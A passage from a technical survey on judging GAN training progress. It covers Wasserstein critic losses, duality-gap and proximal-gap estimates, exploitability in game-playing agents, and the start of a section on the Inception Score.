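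Their test used LSUN-Bedrooms, a collection of bedroom photographs, at 64 by 64 pixels. The critic made five updates on batches of 64 images for every generator update, and they clamped the critic's weights to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each of its updates. For comparison, they trained standard GANs with the non-saturating loss and plotted $\ln 2 - L/2$, where $L$ is the standard discriminator's loss. This quantity is the lower bound on the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) derived above. They ran both methods with three pairings of networks, some convolutional and some fully connected (a simpler design that is not specialized for images).

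| Generator | Discriminator or critic | Wasserstein critic's loss | Standard GAN's JSD estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Convolutional | Falls steadily as samples improve | Rises |
| Convolutional | Convolutional | Falls quickly as samples improve | Rises or stays level as samples improve |
| Fully connected | Fully connected | Stays level, and so do the samples | Goes up and down regardless of the samples |

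The standard GAN's estimate of the Jensen-Shannon divergence was often close to its maximum of 0.69, which means that the discriminator's loss was close to zero. In some of these runs the samples were recognisable bedrooms, and in others the generator had collapsed to a single nonsensical image. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted the generator's loss and found that it did not track sample quality either.

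The estimate can rise while the images get better because it is only a lower bound on the true JSD. If the true JSD is at its maximum throughout training, as the thin-support theorems predict, the estimate can rise only because the discriminator is improving.

The Wasserstein run with two fully connected networks failed because the learning rates were too high. Neither the loss nor the samples improved, so the loss correctly reflected the failure. It also did so in another kind of failure. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained the critic with Adam, an optimiser that carries momentum over from earlier steps, training sometimes became unstable, and the loss blew up as the samples got worse. They switched to an optimiser without momentum.

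Arjovsky and colleagues did not propose the loss as a way to score generative models, because the scale factor was unknown and the critic's size was limited. However, they had used it to check their own experiments "repeatedly and without failure". They also considered the first two rows of the table comparable, since both runs used the same critic.

The evidence that the loss correlates with sample quality is a set of plots from one dataset, with sample images beside them. Arjovsky and colleagues did not measure the correlation, and they smoothed every curve with a median filter, which removes short spikes.

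### Does the critic measure the distance?

Four years later, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, tested whether the loss estimates the distance at all. They used WGAN-GP, a later version that drops the clamping and instead adds a penalty to the critic's objective,

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla_x f(x)\| - 1)^2\big],$$

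where $f$ is the critic, $\lambda$ sets the strength, and the points $x$ lie on straight lines between real and generated images. The penalty pushes the critic's slope towards 1 without strictly enforcing it.

Their first test removed the moving generator. They trained a critic to separate two fixed sets of 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, for 300,000 updates on batches of 64, or about 1,900 passes through each set. The exact earth-mover distance between finite sets can be computed by finding the matching of their images with the smallest total distance, and here it was 41.21. The critic's estimate was about ten times smaller, after they divided it by the steepest slope they found in the critic. The critic's true maximum slope can only be steeper, so dividing by it would have made the estimate smaller still. Changing the penalty strength, batch size, learning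 rate and architecture did not close the gap. In real training the critic's task is harder, because it typically gets ten updates or fewer before the generator changes.

Both sets contained real CIFAR-10 images. If Stanczuk and colleagues drew them at random, both sets came from the same distribution, and the distance between the underlying distributions is zero. The figure of 41.21 would then come entirely from which images landed in which set, and a critic that ignored those chance differences would correctly estimate a small distance. The result does show that the loss is not the distance between the two sets, but it is weaker evidence about a critic trained against a generator whose samples are visibly wrong.

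The second test doesn't have this problem. Stanczuk and colleagues trained a WGAN-GP on two-dimensional points drawn from a mixture of eight Gaussians, and at every iteration they computed the exact distance between 1,000 real and 1,000 generated points. At the end of training, this distance was 6.92 times the normalised loss. Some of that difference may be sampling error, because two sets of 1,000 points from the same mixture would also be some distance apart.

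A loss that is too small by a factor of seven or ten can still be a useful gauge if that factor stays constant, because the loss then falls whenever the distance does. Arjovsky and colleagues had allowed for an unknown scale factor, which comes from the critic's slope. But Stanczuk and colleagues had already divided out the slope, so the remaining error comes from the critic's failure to find the best scoring function, and the size of that error can change during a run.

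Stanczuk and colleagues trained a StyleGAN-based architecture on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and computed the exact distance between each real batch and each generated batch during training. The WGAN-GP loss did not match this distance, and it did not decrease as the faces improved. They concluded that the loss reflects how well the generator is doing compared with the discriminator.

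In the parallel-lines example from the previous section, the generator's line is a distance $\theta$ to the right of the data, and a critic $f(x,y) = -sx$ has a loss of $s\theta$. Early in training, the offset might be 1 and the critic's slope $s$ only 0.2, for a loss of 0.2. Later, the offset might be 0.4 and the slope 0.5, so the loss is the same even though the generator has more than halved its error. If the slope had been at its limit of 1 both times, the loss would have fallen from 1 to 0.4.

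### When an accurate loss is worse

The obvious repair is a better estimator. On the same faces, Stanczuk and colleagues also trained a GAN with the *c-transform*, a method that Mallasto and colleagues had proposed in 2019. Here the network scores only the real images, and a formula supplies the score of a generated image $x$:

$$f^c(x) = \min_y \big[\,\|x - y\| - f(y)\,\big].$$

In theory the minimum is taken over all possible images $y$, but in practice only over a batch. For any pair of images, $f(y) + f^c(x)$ is at most the distance between them, so the sum of the two mean scores cannot exceed the earth-mover distance, and the critic needs no limit on its slope. This loss closely followed the exact distance between batches. But the generated faces were blurry and much less varied than those from the WGAN-GP, whose loss was inaccurate.

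The distance between batches is a poor guide to the distance between distributions. In a standard Gaussian in 20 dimensions, two independent draws are typically about $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$ apart, while a single draw is about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ from the mean. When batches are small, few points have a close neighbour in the other batch, so a batch of copies of the mean is nearer to a real batch than a second real batch would be. Stanczuk and colleagues found this reversal above about 15 dimensions in their own Gaussian test, and they also found it on faces. A batch of copies of the average face had a mean distance of 47.91 from batches of real faces, and a batch of cluster centres, which look like blurred faces, had 39.44. A batch of real faces was farther away than either. A generator could therefore lower this loss by producing blurry averages instead of realistic faces.

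Larger batches do not solve the problem, because the error of the batch distance shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ samples of $d$-dimensional data. Stanczuk and colleagues considered 20 a plausible effective dimension for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and at that dimension reducing the error tenfold takes $10^{20}$ times as many samples.

They also tried the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed version of the earth-mover distance that needs far fewer samples, but the faces were still blurry. They therefore conjectured that the remaining fault is in the underlying measure of distance between images, which compares them pixel by pixel. By this measure, a small change to a photograph, such as different lighting, can put it farther from the original than an unrelated photograph is. If they are right, even a perfect estimate of the earth-mover distance would be a poor guide to how good the images look.

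Stanczuk and colleagues used a different set-up from the 2017 experiment, with a gradient penalty instead of clamped weights, faces instead of bedrooms, and a newer architecture. Their flat curve shows that the agreement between loss and samples depends on the set-up, and that a Wasserstein loss alone does not guarantee it. The curve does not show that Arjovsky and colleagues misread their plots.

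### Learning where the divergence gives no slope

A standard GAN's generator may still be learning when the discriminator loss is stuck near zero. Fedus and colleagues tested a case in which the JSD gives the generator no useful gradient. They generated data along a randomly placed straight line in a higher-dimensional space, with positions along the line drawn from a Gaussian. The generator multiplied a random number by a learned vector and added a learned offset, so its samples also lay on a line. The discriminator had one hidden layer and was updated five times per generator update. Because Fedus and colleagues knew the mean and covariance of the data, they could measure the generator's error without using either loss.

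In a two-dimensional experiment, the generator of a non-saturating GAN started on a line parallel to the data and moved onto the data. The optimal discriminator's loss stays at zero until the two lines coincide, so logging that loss would have shown no progress while the generator approached the data.

The generator's loss explains this. Even when the discriminator is nearly certain that a sample is generated, the non-saturating loss passes on almost the full slope of the raw score. That slope is usually not zero in a network of limited size trained for a limited time. Fedus and colleagues noted that the five discriminator updates did not make the gradient vanish. Arjovsky and Bottou had also found large gradients under this loss, but those were noisy enough to damage an image generator. The gradients here were good enough to solve a much smaller problem.

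The picture of the successful run comes from a single random seed. Fedus and colleagues acknowledged this and argued, fairly, that one success is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, but it does not show that the method is reliable. Over 1,000 runs per setting, the non-saturating GAN without a penalty was the method most sensitive to learning rate and dimension, and its fit could worsen as the dimension grew. When they gave the generator more random inputs than the task required, some poor starting points led to mode collapse.

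Adding a gradient penalty to the non-saturating GAN made it more robust, both on these lines and on images. One of the two penalties tested came from WGAN-GP, where its justification rests on the earth-mover distance, which gives no reason to expect the penalty to help a GAN with a different loss. With a penalty and one discriminator update per generator update, the non-saturating GAN performed about as well on images as WGAN-GP did with five. Stanczuk and colleagues later saw a similar effect on a small synthetic task, where using discriminators whose slope could not exceed 1 by construction helped both the standard GAN and the Wasserstein GAN. Limiting the slope therefore seems to account for much of the benefit that people first credited to the earth-mover distance.

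### When the curve is worth reading

The constraint also affects whether the discriminator's scores can track quality. Eghbal-zadeh and Widmer (2017), in the workshop paper *Likelihood Estimation for Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained standard GANs on CIFAR-10 with and without clamped weights and plotted the discriminator's raw scores for real and generated images. Without clamping, the two sets of scores were no more alike at epoch 13 than at epoch 1, although the images had improved. With clamping, they started far apart and moved closer together. Both runs used the standard loss, so a discriminator trained with that loss can give a useful signal if something limits its slope. The comparison is short, though, and they also penalised large weights and updated the clamped discriminator five times as often as the generator, so clamping may not explain the whole difference.

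Even when the discriminator's slope is penalized, the generator's loss can rise because the discriminator is improving faster than the generator. *EmbeddGAN* (2026) is a recent example. Its generator trains against a network that maps images to vectors, and the generator's loss is larger when the vectors of real and generated images are easier to tell apart. The runs used $R_1$, the penalty on the discriminator's slope at real examples. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the loss dropped from about 0.5 to 0.2 by epoch 50 and stayed there. On CelebA, it settled at 0.45 to 0.50 by epoch 25 and then crept up to between 0.55 and 0.60 by epoch 300. The paper attributes this rise to the embedding network continuing to improve faster than the generator, rather than to the generator getting worse. Stanczuk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about WGAN-GP.

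The CIFAR-10 run shows that a low loss can be misleading. The loss swung between nearly zero and 0.45 for the first 70 epochs, and around epoch 270 it dropped to nearly zero again before recovering. Zero would be the ideal value if the opponent were at its best response, but *EmbeddGAN* describes the drop around epoch 270 as a brief collapse. By epoch 300 the model had matched WGAN-GP on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares samples with real images through a separate image network.

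One can test whether a critic is close to its best response by freezing the generator at a checkpoint and continuing to train the critic. If the gap between the critic's scores on real and generated images widens a lot, the logged loss mostly reflected an undertrained critic. If the gap hardly widens, the logged value may have been close to the most that this critic could find, or training may have stalled before the critic reached its best response. The CIFAR-10 test with fixed sets suggests that such stalling can happen, since the critic there was still far from the exact distance after 300,000 updates. A stable gap therefore doesn't prove that the logged value was accurate.

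Critic losses are comparable between runs only when the runs use the same critic architecture and the same constraint. A different architecture changes the unknown scale of the loss, as does a different penalty strength, because the penalty determines how steep the critic becomes. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) tried penalty strengths of 1, 5, 10 and 20 on CIFAR-10 for its own method and for WGAN-GP, and chose among them by FID. Both methods had their best FID at 5, not at the common default of 10. Ranking the settings by critic loss would have meant comparing numbers on four different scales.

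Within a single run, with the critic's design fixed, a sudden jump or drop in the loss is a good reason to look at the samples. A slow drift is harder to interpret, because either the generator or the critic can cause it.

Fedus and colleagues removed most of these ambiguities by evaluating their image GANs with an *independent critic*, a Wasserstein critic separate from the one in training, which compares generated images with validation images. The generator never trains against this critic, so it cannot adapt to it. On CelebA, some settings of WGAN-GP had produced pictures that did not look like faces, and the independent critic separated them from real images. It also gave poor values to two runs of a penalised non-saturating GAN that had suffered mode collapse.

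The independent critic did not settle which method was better. On CIFAR-10 it favoured WGAN-GP, while the Inception Score, which rates images with a pretrained classifier, favoured the non-saturating GAN with a penalty. A Wasserstein critic may give better scores to generators trained against another Wasserstein critic.

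## Measuring convergence by the duality gap

Fedus and colleagues evaluated a generator with an independent critic that it had never trained against. The duality gap extends this idea by testing the generator and the discriminator each against the strongest new opponent available. Grnarova and colleagues proposed the gap as the GAN counterpart of a test loss, a single curve that would show when to stop training. It needs no labels or pretrained network, so it also works on data other than photographs.

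### Definition and lower bound

For a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$, with $M$ the game value defined earlier, the gap is

$$\mathrm{DG}(G, D) = \max_{D'} M(G, D') \;-\; \min_{G'} M(G', D).$$

The first term is the minimax loss, the value when $G$ faces its best-response discriminator, and the second is the value when $D$ faces its best-response generator. The current value $M(G, D)$ lies between the two, because a player that switches to its best response cannot do worse. The gap is therefore the sum of what each player could gain by switching, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium.

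If both networks can represent any function, the gap is at least the JSD between the data and the samples. The proof is short. The best discriminator against $G$ brings the first term to $-\ln 2 + \mathrm{JSD}(p,q)$, as shown above. For the second term, consider a generator that reproduces the data exactly. The discriminator then receives real and generated examples from the same distribution, and its value is at most $-\ln 2$, the value of a constant 1/2. The best-response generator brings $M$ at least as low as this one does, so the second term is also at most $-\ln 2$, and

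$$\mathrm{DG}(G, D) \;\ge\; \big(-\ln 2 + \mathrm{JSD}(p,q)\big) - (-\ln 2) = \mathrm{JSD}(p,q).$$

The duality gap gives an upper bound on the JSD, which the discriminator's loss does not. A gap of 0.01, if computed exactly, would prove that the JSD is at most 0.01.

The reverse does not hold, because the gap also depends on the discriminator. Suppose that $q = p$ and that the discriminator outputs 0.6 on half of the data and 0.4 on the other half. The minimax loss has its ideal value of −0.693. But a new generator could lower $M$ to −0.815 by putting all its samples where the discriminator outputs 0.6. The gap is therefore 0.122, even though the current generator is perfect.

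In the earlier example with four equally common modes, a discriminator stuck at 1/2 has a loss of 1.386, the equilibrium value, even against a generator that produces only one mode. The best response to that generator reaches a game value of −0.313. Against the constant discriminator, every generator gets −0.693. The gap is $-0.313 - (-0.693) = 0.380$, exactly the JSD. Other discriminators give the same generator a different gap:

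| Discriminator's outputs | Its loss | Minimax loss | Value against its best-response generator | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 everywhere | 1.386 | −0.313 | −0.693 | 0.38 |
| 0.45 on the generator's mode, 0.55 on the other three | 1.246 | −0.313 | −0.723 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 on the generator's mode, 1 on the other three | 0.626 | −0.313 | $-\infty$ | infinite |

The minimax loss is the same in every row because it depends only on the generator. The discriminator in the last row is the best response. It assigns probability 1 to examples from the three missing modes, so a generator that switched to those modes would fool it completely, and the gap is infinite. Real networks usually output less than 1, so their gaps are large but finite. Some gaps in the experiments below exceed 10. Nearly all of such a gap must come from the discriminator's weakness, because the minimax loss can never exceed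 zero.

### Searching for the worst opponents

Finding either best response exactly means solving an optimisation problem with many local solutions. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, describe the exact gap as NP-hard to compute. Grnarova and colleagues estimate it with ordinary gradient training:

1. Pause the run at some step and copy both networks.
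2. Hold the original generator fixed and train the copied discriminator for a set number of steps to raise $M$.
3. Hold the original discriminator fixed and train the copied generator for a set number of steps to lower $M$.
4. Evaluate $M$ for both pairs on fresh data and subtract.

Starting each search from the current weights saves time. It should also keep the estimate from going negative, because both searches begin at $M(G, D)$ and one tries to raise this value while the other tries to lower it. The procedure splits the dataset into three parts, one for training the GAN, one for finding the worst opponents and one for the final evaluation. Without this split, the discriminator being searched for could memorise the images on which it was later scored.

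Grnarova and colleagues also tried a method that takes less compute because it skips the training in steps 2 and 3. They saved ten snapshots of both networks, spread over two epochs of the run, and used the most damaging discriminator and generator among them. Snapshots from before and after the evaluated step worked better than earlier ones alone, but using later snapshots requires training to continue past that step. Sidheekh and colleagues objected that the run may never have produced anything close to the worst opponent.

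Both methods can fall short of a best response but cannot exceed it, so apart from sampling error they underestimate the gap. If each search gets within $\varepsilon$ of its optimum, the estimate is at least $\mathrm{JSD} - 2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an estimated gap of 0.05 is compatible with a JSD of 0.25. Because $\varepsilon$ is unknown in a real run, a small estimated gap does not guarantee a small JSD, as a small exact gap would. The estimated minimax loss still gives a lower bound on the JSD, as the logged loss does, and the bound is tighter if the search has improved the discriminator.

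### Experiments

Grnarova and colleagues began with two-dimensional points drawn from mixtures of 8, 20 and 25 Gaussians, where they could count the modes. For each mixture they trained the same small networks with two sets of learning rates, one of which made training unstable. The last column of the table gives the number of generated points, out of 2,400, that lay within three standard deviations of a mode's centre.

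| Data | Training | Gap | Modes covered | Points near a mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, 8 modes | Stable | 0.04 | 8 | 2,375 |
| Ring, 8 modes | Unstable | 13 | 2 | 152 |
| Spiral, 20 modes | Stable | 0.14 | 20 | 1,999 |
| Spiral, 20 modes | Unstable | 1.22 | 1 | 1,724 |
| Grid, 25 modes | Stable | 0.03 | 25 | 2,370 |
| Grid, 25 modes | Unstable | 12.09 | 3 | 37 |

The duality gap easily separates good runs from bad ones. During stable runs, though, the minimax loss tracked the generator's quality more closely. Its correlation with the number of modes was between −0.93 and −0.97 on the three mixtures, compared with −0.59 to −0.71 for the gap.

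A generator can also collapse and stop changing. Grnarova and colleagues trained a GAN on MNIST whose generator kept producing a single class of digit. The duality gap, estimated with 400 search steps, was flat, as it would be after successful training, but clearly above zero. A reader of the curve therefore needs to check its level as well as its trend.

Another test used seven Gaussians arranged in a circle on a plane in three-dimensional space, so the data had the thin support that causes trouble in theory. In earlier work, GANs without a regulariser had collapsed on these data in every run after 50,000 steps. The duality gap of an unregularised GAN fell to a small value, stayed there until about step 40,000 and then rose as the generator collapsed. With regularisation, the gap quickly fell to near zero and remained stable. An engineer could have used the unregularised GAN's curve to choose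 a stopping point between steps 20,000 and 40,000 without looking at any samples.

The most interesting application is to data for which nobody had designed a quality score. A WGAN-GP was trained to imitate simulations of how matter is distributed in the universe. Cosmologists judge such images by their mass histogram, peak histogram and power spectral density. Grnarova and colleagues measured the error in each of these statistics between generated and real images, then correlated it with three general measures.

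| Measure | Mass histogram | Peak histogram | Power spectral density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duality gap | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Minimax loss | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| FID | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

FID does worst, which Grnarova and colleagues attributed to its use of a network trained on natural photographs. The minimax loss again does better than the gap. A correlation of 0.38 is weak for a measure meant to replace the statistic, and these results support using the gap mainly where no domain-specific score exists.

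The comparison on CIFAR-10 covered four kinds of GAN. Two of them used spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights to limit how quickly the network's output can change as its input changes. The last two columns of the table give the correlation with FID during training.

| Model | FID | Gap | Minimax loss | Gap and FID | Minimax loss and FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN | 28.65 | 2.36 | −1.07 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
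| With spectral normalisation | 22.25 | 0.21 | −1.31 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| With spectral normalisation and gradient penalty | 23.46 | 0.23 | −1.30 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| WGAN-GP | 72.23 | 4.53 | −0.20 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

FID, the Inception Score, the duality gap and the minimax loss all ranked the four models in the same order. However, the sample is small, one model was far behind the rest, and the gaps of the two best differ by only 0.02. FID took 120.50 seconds to compute and the Inception Score 47.33, against 27.22 for the duality gap and 7.38 for the minimax loss. The last two times are for searches of 150 steps and would grow with longer searches.

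The 0.32 in the first row is the clearest failure. Without regularisation, the gap hardly followed FID, while the minimax loss followed it closely. Grnarova and colleagues suspected that the generator was improving while the discriminator got worse. That would raise the second part of the gap and hide the improvement in the first, much as the gap in the four-mode table changes while the generator stays the same. The first part, the minimax loss, is usually the better measure of sample quality. The full gap adds information about whether the generator and discriminator are at equilibrium.

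### How long to search

Three of the four minimax losses in the CIFAR-10 table are below −0.693, the lowest value possible when each term has a factor of one half. The column evidently omits that factor, which makes the lowest value −1.386. A loss of −1.31 therefore shows only that the JSD is at least 0.038. After 150 steps the search discriminator could barely tell the images from real ones, but an FID of 22 is far from zero, so a longer search would probably have found a larger difference.

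Searching for as long as possible, however, can make the measure useless for ranking generators. In Arjovsky and Bottou's frozen-generator test, all the new discriminators became perfect, and with such discriminators the minimax loss would be at its maximum for every generator. The measure is useful on images because the search is short or the search network is limited, and each value is specific to the search that produced it.

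Comparing GANs by their estimated gaps therefore requires using the same search for each one. Grnarova and colleagues trained five GANs with different learning rates on the ring and estimated each gap with 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 steps. The estimates rose from 10.02 to 12.3 and from 10.84 to 13.7 for the two collapsed GANs, but stayed at or below 0.06 for the three good ones. The order of the five never changed. With one-dimensional Gaussian data, they could also find the worst generator by an exhaustive grid search, and the quick estimate had a correlation of 0.81 with the gap calculated that way. Both checks used very small problems.

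Another of their checks looks wrong. In a mode-dropping task, the average minimax loss was −3.14 with six classes present, far below the −1.386 that a discriminator gets by always outputting 1/2. A true best response cannot do worse than that constant, so either the search ended with a discriminator worse than guessing on the test images, or this check used yet another scale. The loss still fell as more classes were present, as it should.

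### When the search does not move

Sidheekh and colleagues pointed out that GAN training can settle at a point where the gradient is zero even though one player could improve by moving farther away. The worst-case copies start at the same point, and gradient descent can't move them from it. Both terms of the gap then equal the current game value, so the estimate is zero.

In the four-mode example, suppose that the discriminator has one hidden layer of rectifiers and outputs 1/2 because all its weights are zero. The gradient for the output weights is multiplied by the hidden layer's outputs, and the gradient for the hidden weights is multiplied by the output weights. Both factors are zero, so no weight changes. The search leaves the discriminator at 1/2 and gives an estimated gap of $-0.693 - (-0.693) = 0$, although the true gap is 0.380.

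Their remedy is the *perturbed duality gap*, which adds a small random number between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$ to every weight of the copied network before the search starts. The justification is a theorem about saddle points, which are stationary points where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Gradient descent fails to escape such a point only from starting positions that fill a tiny part of its neighbourhood, so a random displacement almost always lands outside them. But near a local equilibrium, the search should return to where it began.

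Sidheekh and colleagues produced converging, collapsing and diverging runs by changing the learning rates and the order of updates. On Gaussian mixtures, the plain estimate settled near zero in all three cases, whereas the perturbed estimate did so only when training had converged. On MNIST, with several types of GAN and 400 search steps, the plain estimate again went to zero in runs that diverged. The perturbed estimate also distinguished converging from diverging runs of a WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

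These results seem to conflict with the gaps of 12 and 13 that Grnarova and colleagues found for collapsed generators using the plain estimate. Those generators were still jumping between modes, so their gradients had presumably not vanished. But the generator stuck on one digit class also had a plain gap above zero. The plain estimate evidently misses some settled collapses but not all, so a value near zero is weak evidence of convergence until a perturbed search confirms it.

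The size of the perturbation, $\sigma$, has to be chosen. As $\sigma$ increased, the estimated gap in converged runs rose steadily and varied more between trials, so too large a value makes a converged run look as if it has not converged. Sidheekh and colleagues found that a $\sigma$ about equal to the standard deviation of the network's weights distinguished converged runs from the others. On the ring, fewer than 200 search steps were enough.

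They also used the perturbed gap to control training. A small controller network decided when to update the generator and when to update the discriminator, and its reward rose as the gap shrank. After learning on the ring, it controlled a WGAN-GP on the grid and on MNIST, and both runs converged faster than with the usual five discriminator updates per generator update. They checked these runs with separate measures, KL divergence on the grid and the Inception Score on MNIST.

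### GANs that have no equilibrium

A gap of zero marks an equilibrium, but some GANs have no equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) proved this in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* for simple cases in which the generator cannot match the data. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and a limit on the generator's weights keeps the standard deviation of its samples at or below 1. The generator's closest match is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Extreme values are then mostly real, so the best discriminator gives points farther from 0 a higher probability of being real. With that discriminator fixed, the generator can lower its loss by shifting all its samples to one side, so the pair is not an equilibrium. No other pair is an equilibrium either, because in a zero-sum game an equilibrium generator must minimize the loss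 it gets against its best discriminator, and only this generator does.

Farnia and Ozdaglar's theorem on GANs that have no equilibrium covers the classic GAN and two kinds of Wasserstein GAN, under conditions on the dimensions and the discriminators. It depends on the direction of the mismatch between the data and the generator, since both Wasserstein versions do have an equilibrium when the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce. Farnia and Ozdaglar expected the result to matter in practice because image generators often have limits on their weights similar to those in the theorem.

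One experiment ran half of the duality-gap search on trained networks. A Wasserstein GAN with clamped weights, a WGAN-GP and a spectrally normalised GAN were each trained on MNIST and on CelebA for 200,000 generator updates. The discriminator was then frozen and the generator trained for another 10,000 updates. At an equilibrium, the generator's objective could not have fallen. In all six cases it fell quickly, and the images lost their quality completely. The generators had produced good images only while the discriminator was also being updated.

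Such a GAN has a large duality gap although its samples are good. The spectrally normalised GAN on CIFAR-10 in the earlier table had a gap of only 0.21, but that search ran for 150 steps and this one for 10,000, so the difference may come mostly from how long each search ran against the frozen discriminator. Equilibria exist far more generally when each player draws its network at random from a distribution, and Grnarova and colleagues defined the gap for that case too, but a trained GAN is a single pair of networks.

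Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed a weaker notion, the *proximal equilibrium*, which lets the discriminator respond to a change in the generator before anyone scores that change. It replaces the game value with

$$M^{\lambda}(G, D) = \max_{\tilde D}\; M(G, \tilde D) - \lambda\,\|\tilde D - D\|^2,$$

where the last term charges the discriminator for moving away from $D$. In practice the norm compares the slopes of the two discriminators at real examples. With a very large $\lambda$, the discriminator cannot respond at all, which gives back the ordinary equilibrium. With $\lambda = 0$ it responds freely, as in a game where the generator moves first and the discriminator second, known as a Stackelberg game.

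In *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021) built a gap on this value:

$$\mathrm{DG}^{\lambda}(G, D) = \max_{D'} M(G, D') - \min_{G'} M^{\lambda}(G', D).$$

They proved that the proximal gap is at least the JSD minus $\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest JSD that any generator of the given kind can reach. A good but limited generator can therefore have a proximal gap of zero. Estimating the proximal gap takes more computation, because every step of the generator search needs its own short round of discriminator training. They used 20 such steps and $\lambda = 0.1$.

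For a Wasserstein GAN with clamped weights, they computed both gaps throughout training and correlated them with FID:

| Dataset | Plain gap and FID | Proximal gap and FID |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.845 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.213 | 0.738 |
| CelebA | 0.263 | 0.699 |

The proximal gap went to nearly zero as the images became good, and the plain gap did not. Changing $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 1 made almost no difference at the end of training. When $\lambda$ was above about 10 on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the proximal gap rose sharply and began to behave like the plain gap, but on MNIST this happened only at about 10,000. The MNIST run was apparently much closer to an ordinary equilibrium.

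At $\lambda = 0$ the second term is the lowest minimax loss that any generator can reach, regardless of the current discriminator, so the proximal gap equals the generator's minimax loss minus a constant. A small $\lambda$ should therefore give a curve close in shape to the minimax loss, which had already followed FID well in the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison. The published correlations compare only the two gaps, so they do not show how much the proximal gap adds beyond the minimax loss. Sidheekh and colleagues preferred the proximal gap because its target is always zero, while the ideal minimax loss depends on the type of GAN.

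In *What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?*, Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to measure how well the solution of a minimax problem performs on unseen data. They found that a measure based on the duality gap is suitable only when the problem has a global saddle point, and that the minimax loss alone fails in a simple example. They instead proposed the *primal gap*, the same difference between the minimax loss on the true distribution and its minimum over all models.

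### Exploitability and recent uses

Researchers who build game-playing agents have long faced the same problem, since a good record against current opponents does not prove that an agent plays well. Their standard measure is *exploitability*, which is based on how much each player could gain by switching to a best response. In a two-player zero-sum game, the sum of these gains is the duality gap. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines exploitability as half of this gap.

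One of their experiments is a direct parallel to the discriminator's loss. They trained an agent with a common reinforcement-learning method and tested it against a near-perfect strategy in two small games. The near-perfect strategy won about 30% as much as a best response would have in Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, and 87% as much in Liar's Dice. A strategy close to equilibrium is hard to beat, but it is not designed to exploit its opponent's mistakes. Results against a strong fixed opponent therefore understate an agent's weakness, by an amount that differs from game to game.

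For games too large to solve, Timbers and colleagues froze the agent and trained a new one to beat it, using a tree search guided by a neural network. This exploiter's winnings are a lower bound on the most any opponent could win from the agent. In the two small games, the exploiter recovered between 86% and 97% of the exact value. In a large simplified version of no-limit poker, it recovered 99% against a player that acts at random but only 69% against one that always calls. An older search built on poker knowledge recovered 65% against the random player and 99% against the one that always calls.

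Chess and Go show how differently a failed and a successful search should count. In chess, the exploiter beat an agent trained for 50,000 batches but found nothing against versions trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues did not conclude that those versions were safe. They suspected that the exploiter never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, it beat an agent that had won every game against two established Go programs. It did so by steering play to a nearly full board, where the agent passed at the wrong moment and lost under the computer's scoring rules. (Human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the game as a win for the agent.)

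Exploitability can be the same for players of very different quality, just as a perfect discriminator's loss can be the same for generators of very different quality. A strong chess agent that loses to one clever line of play and an agent that always resigns are both fully exploitable. Timbers and colleagues suggested recording how much training the exploiter needs. The corresponding measure for a GAN would be the number of training steps a new discriminator takes to reach a given loss against the frozen generator.

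*ApproxED* (2023) trains players to minimise an approximation of exploitability, using learned best responses, and outperformed earlier methods that often cycled or diverged. *Theoretical Analysis of Measure Consistency Regularization for Partially Observed Data* (2026) uses the duality gap to bound how far a penalty term is from its optimum when some of the data are missing. *Beyond Gaussian Assumptions* (2026) proposes monitoring the sum of both players' possible gains, which it calls the *game gap*, and proves that the objective's current value is no farther from the game's value than the larger of the two gains. The bounds in the last two papers assume exact best responses, so a short search for those responses can make either bound look tighter than it is.

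*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) handles the problem more carefully, in a setting with thousands of interacting agents. It freezes every agent except one and trains three best responses for that agent, each with a different method and 50,000 simulated episodes. It then subtracts the original policy's score from the highest of the three scores and reports the difference as "estimated exploitability", stating that the true value may be higher.

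## Scoring samples against real data with FID

The estimated duality gap depends on the networks used to search for stronger opponents and on how long the search runs. A simpler method, scoring the samples with a network outside the game, already existed.

The usual score for a generative model is the probability it gives to real examples it has never seen. A GAN's generator produces samples but not their probabilities. People can compare the images by eye instead, but Lucic, Kurach and colleagues called such comparisons subjective and possibly misleading in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017).

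### The Inception Score

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) introduced the Inception Score. It uses Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes of object. For each generated image $x$ the classifier outputs a probability for every class, $p(y|x)$. Averaging these over all the generated images gives $p(y)$, and the score is

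$$\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y))\big]\Big).$$

The Inception Score is high when the classifier assigns each image to one class with high confidence and the images spread over many classes. A generator scores $e^{\ln 2} = 2$ if half its images are unmistakably cats and the other half unmistakably dogs. A generator that produces only cats scores 1, the lowest possible value.

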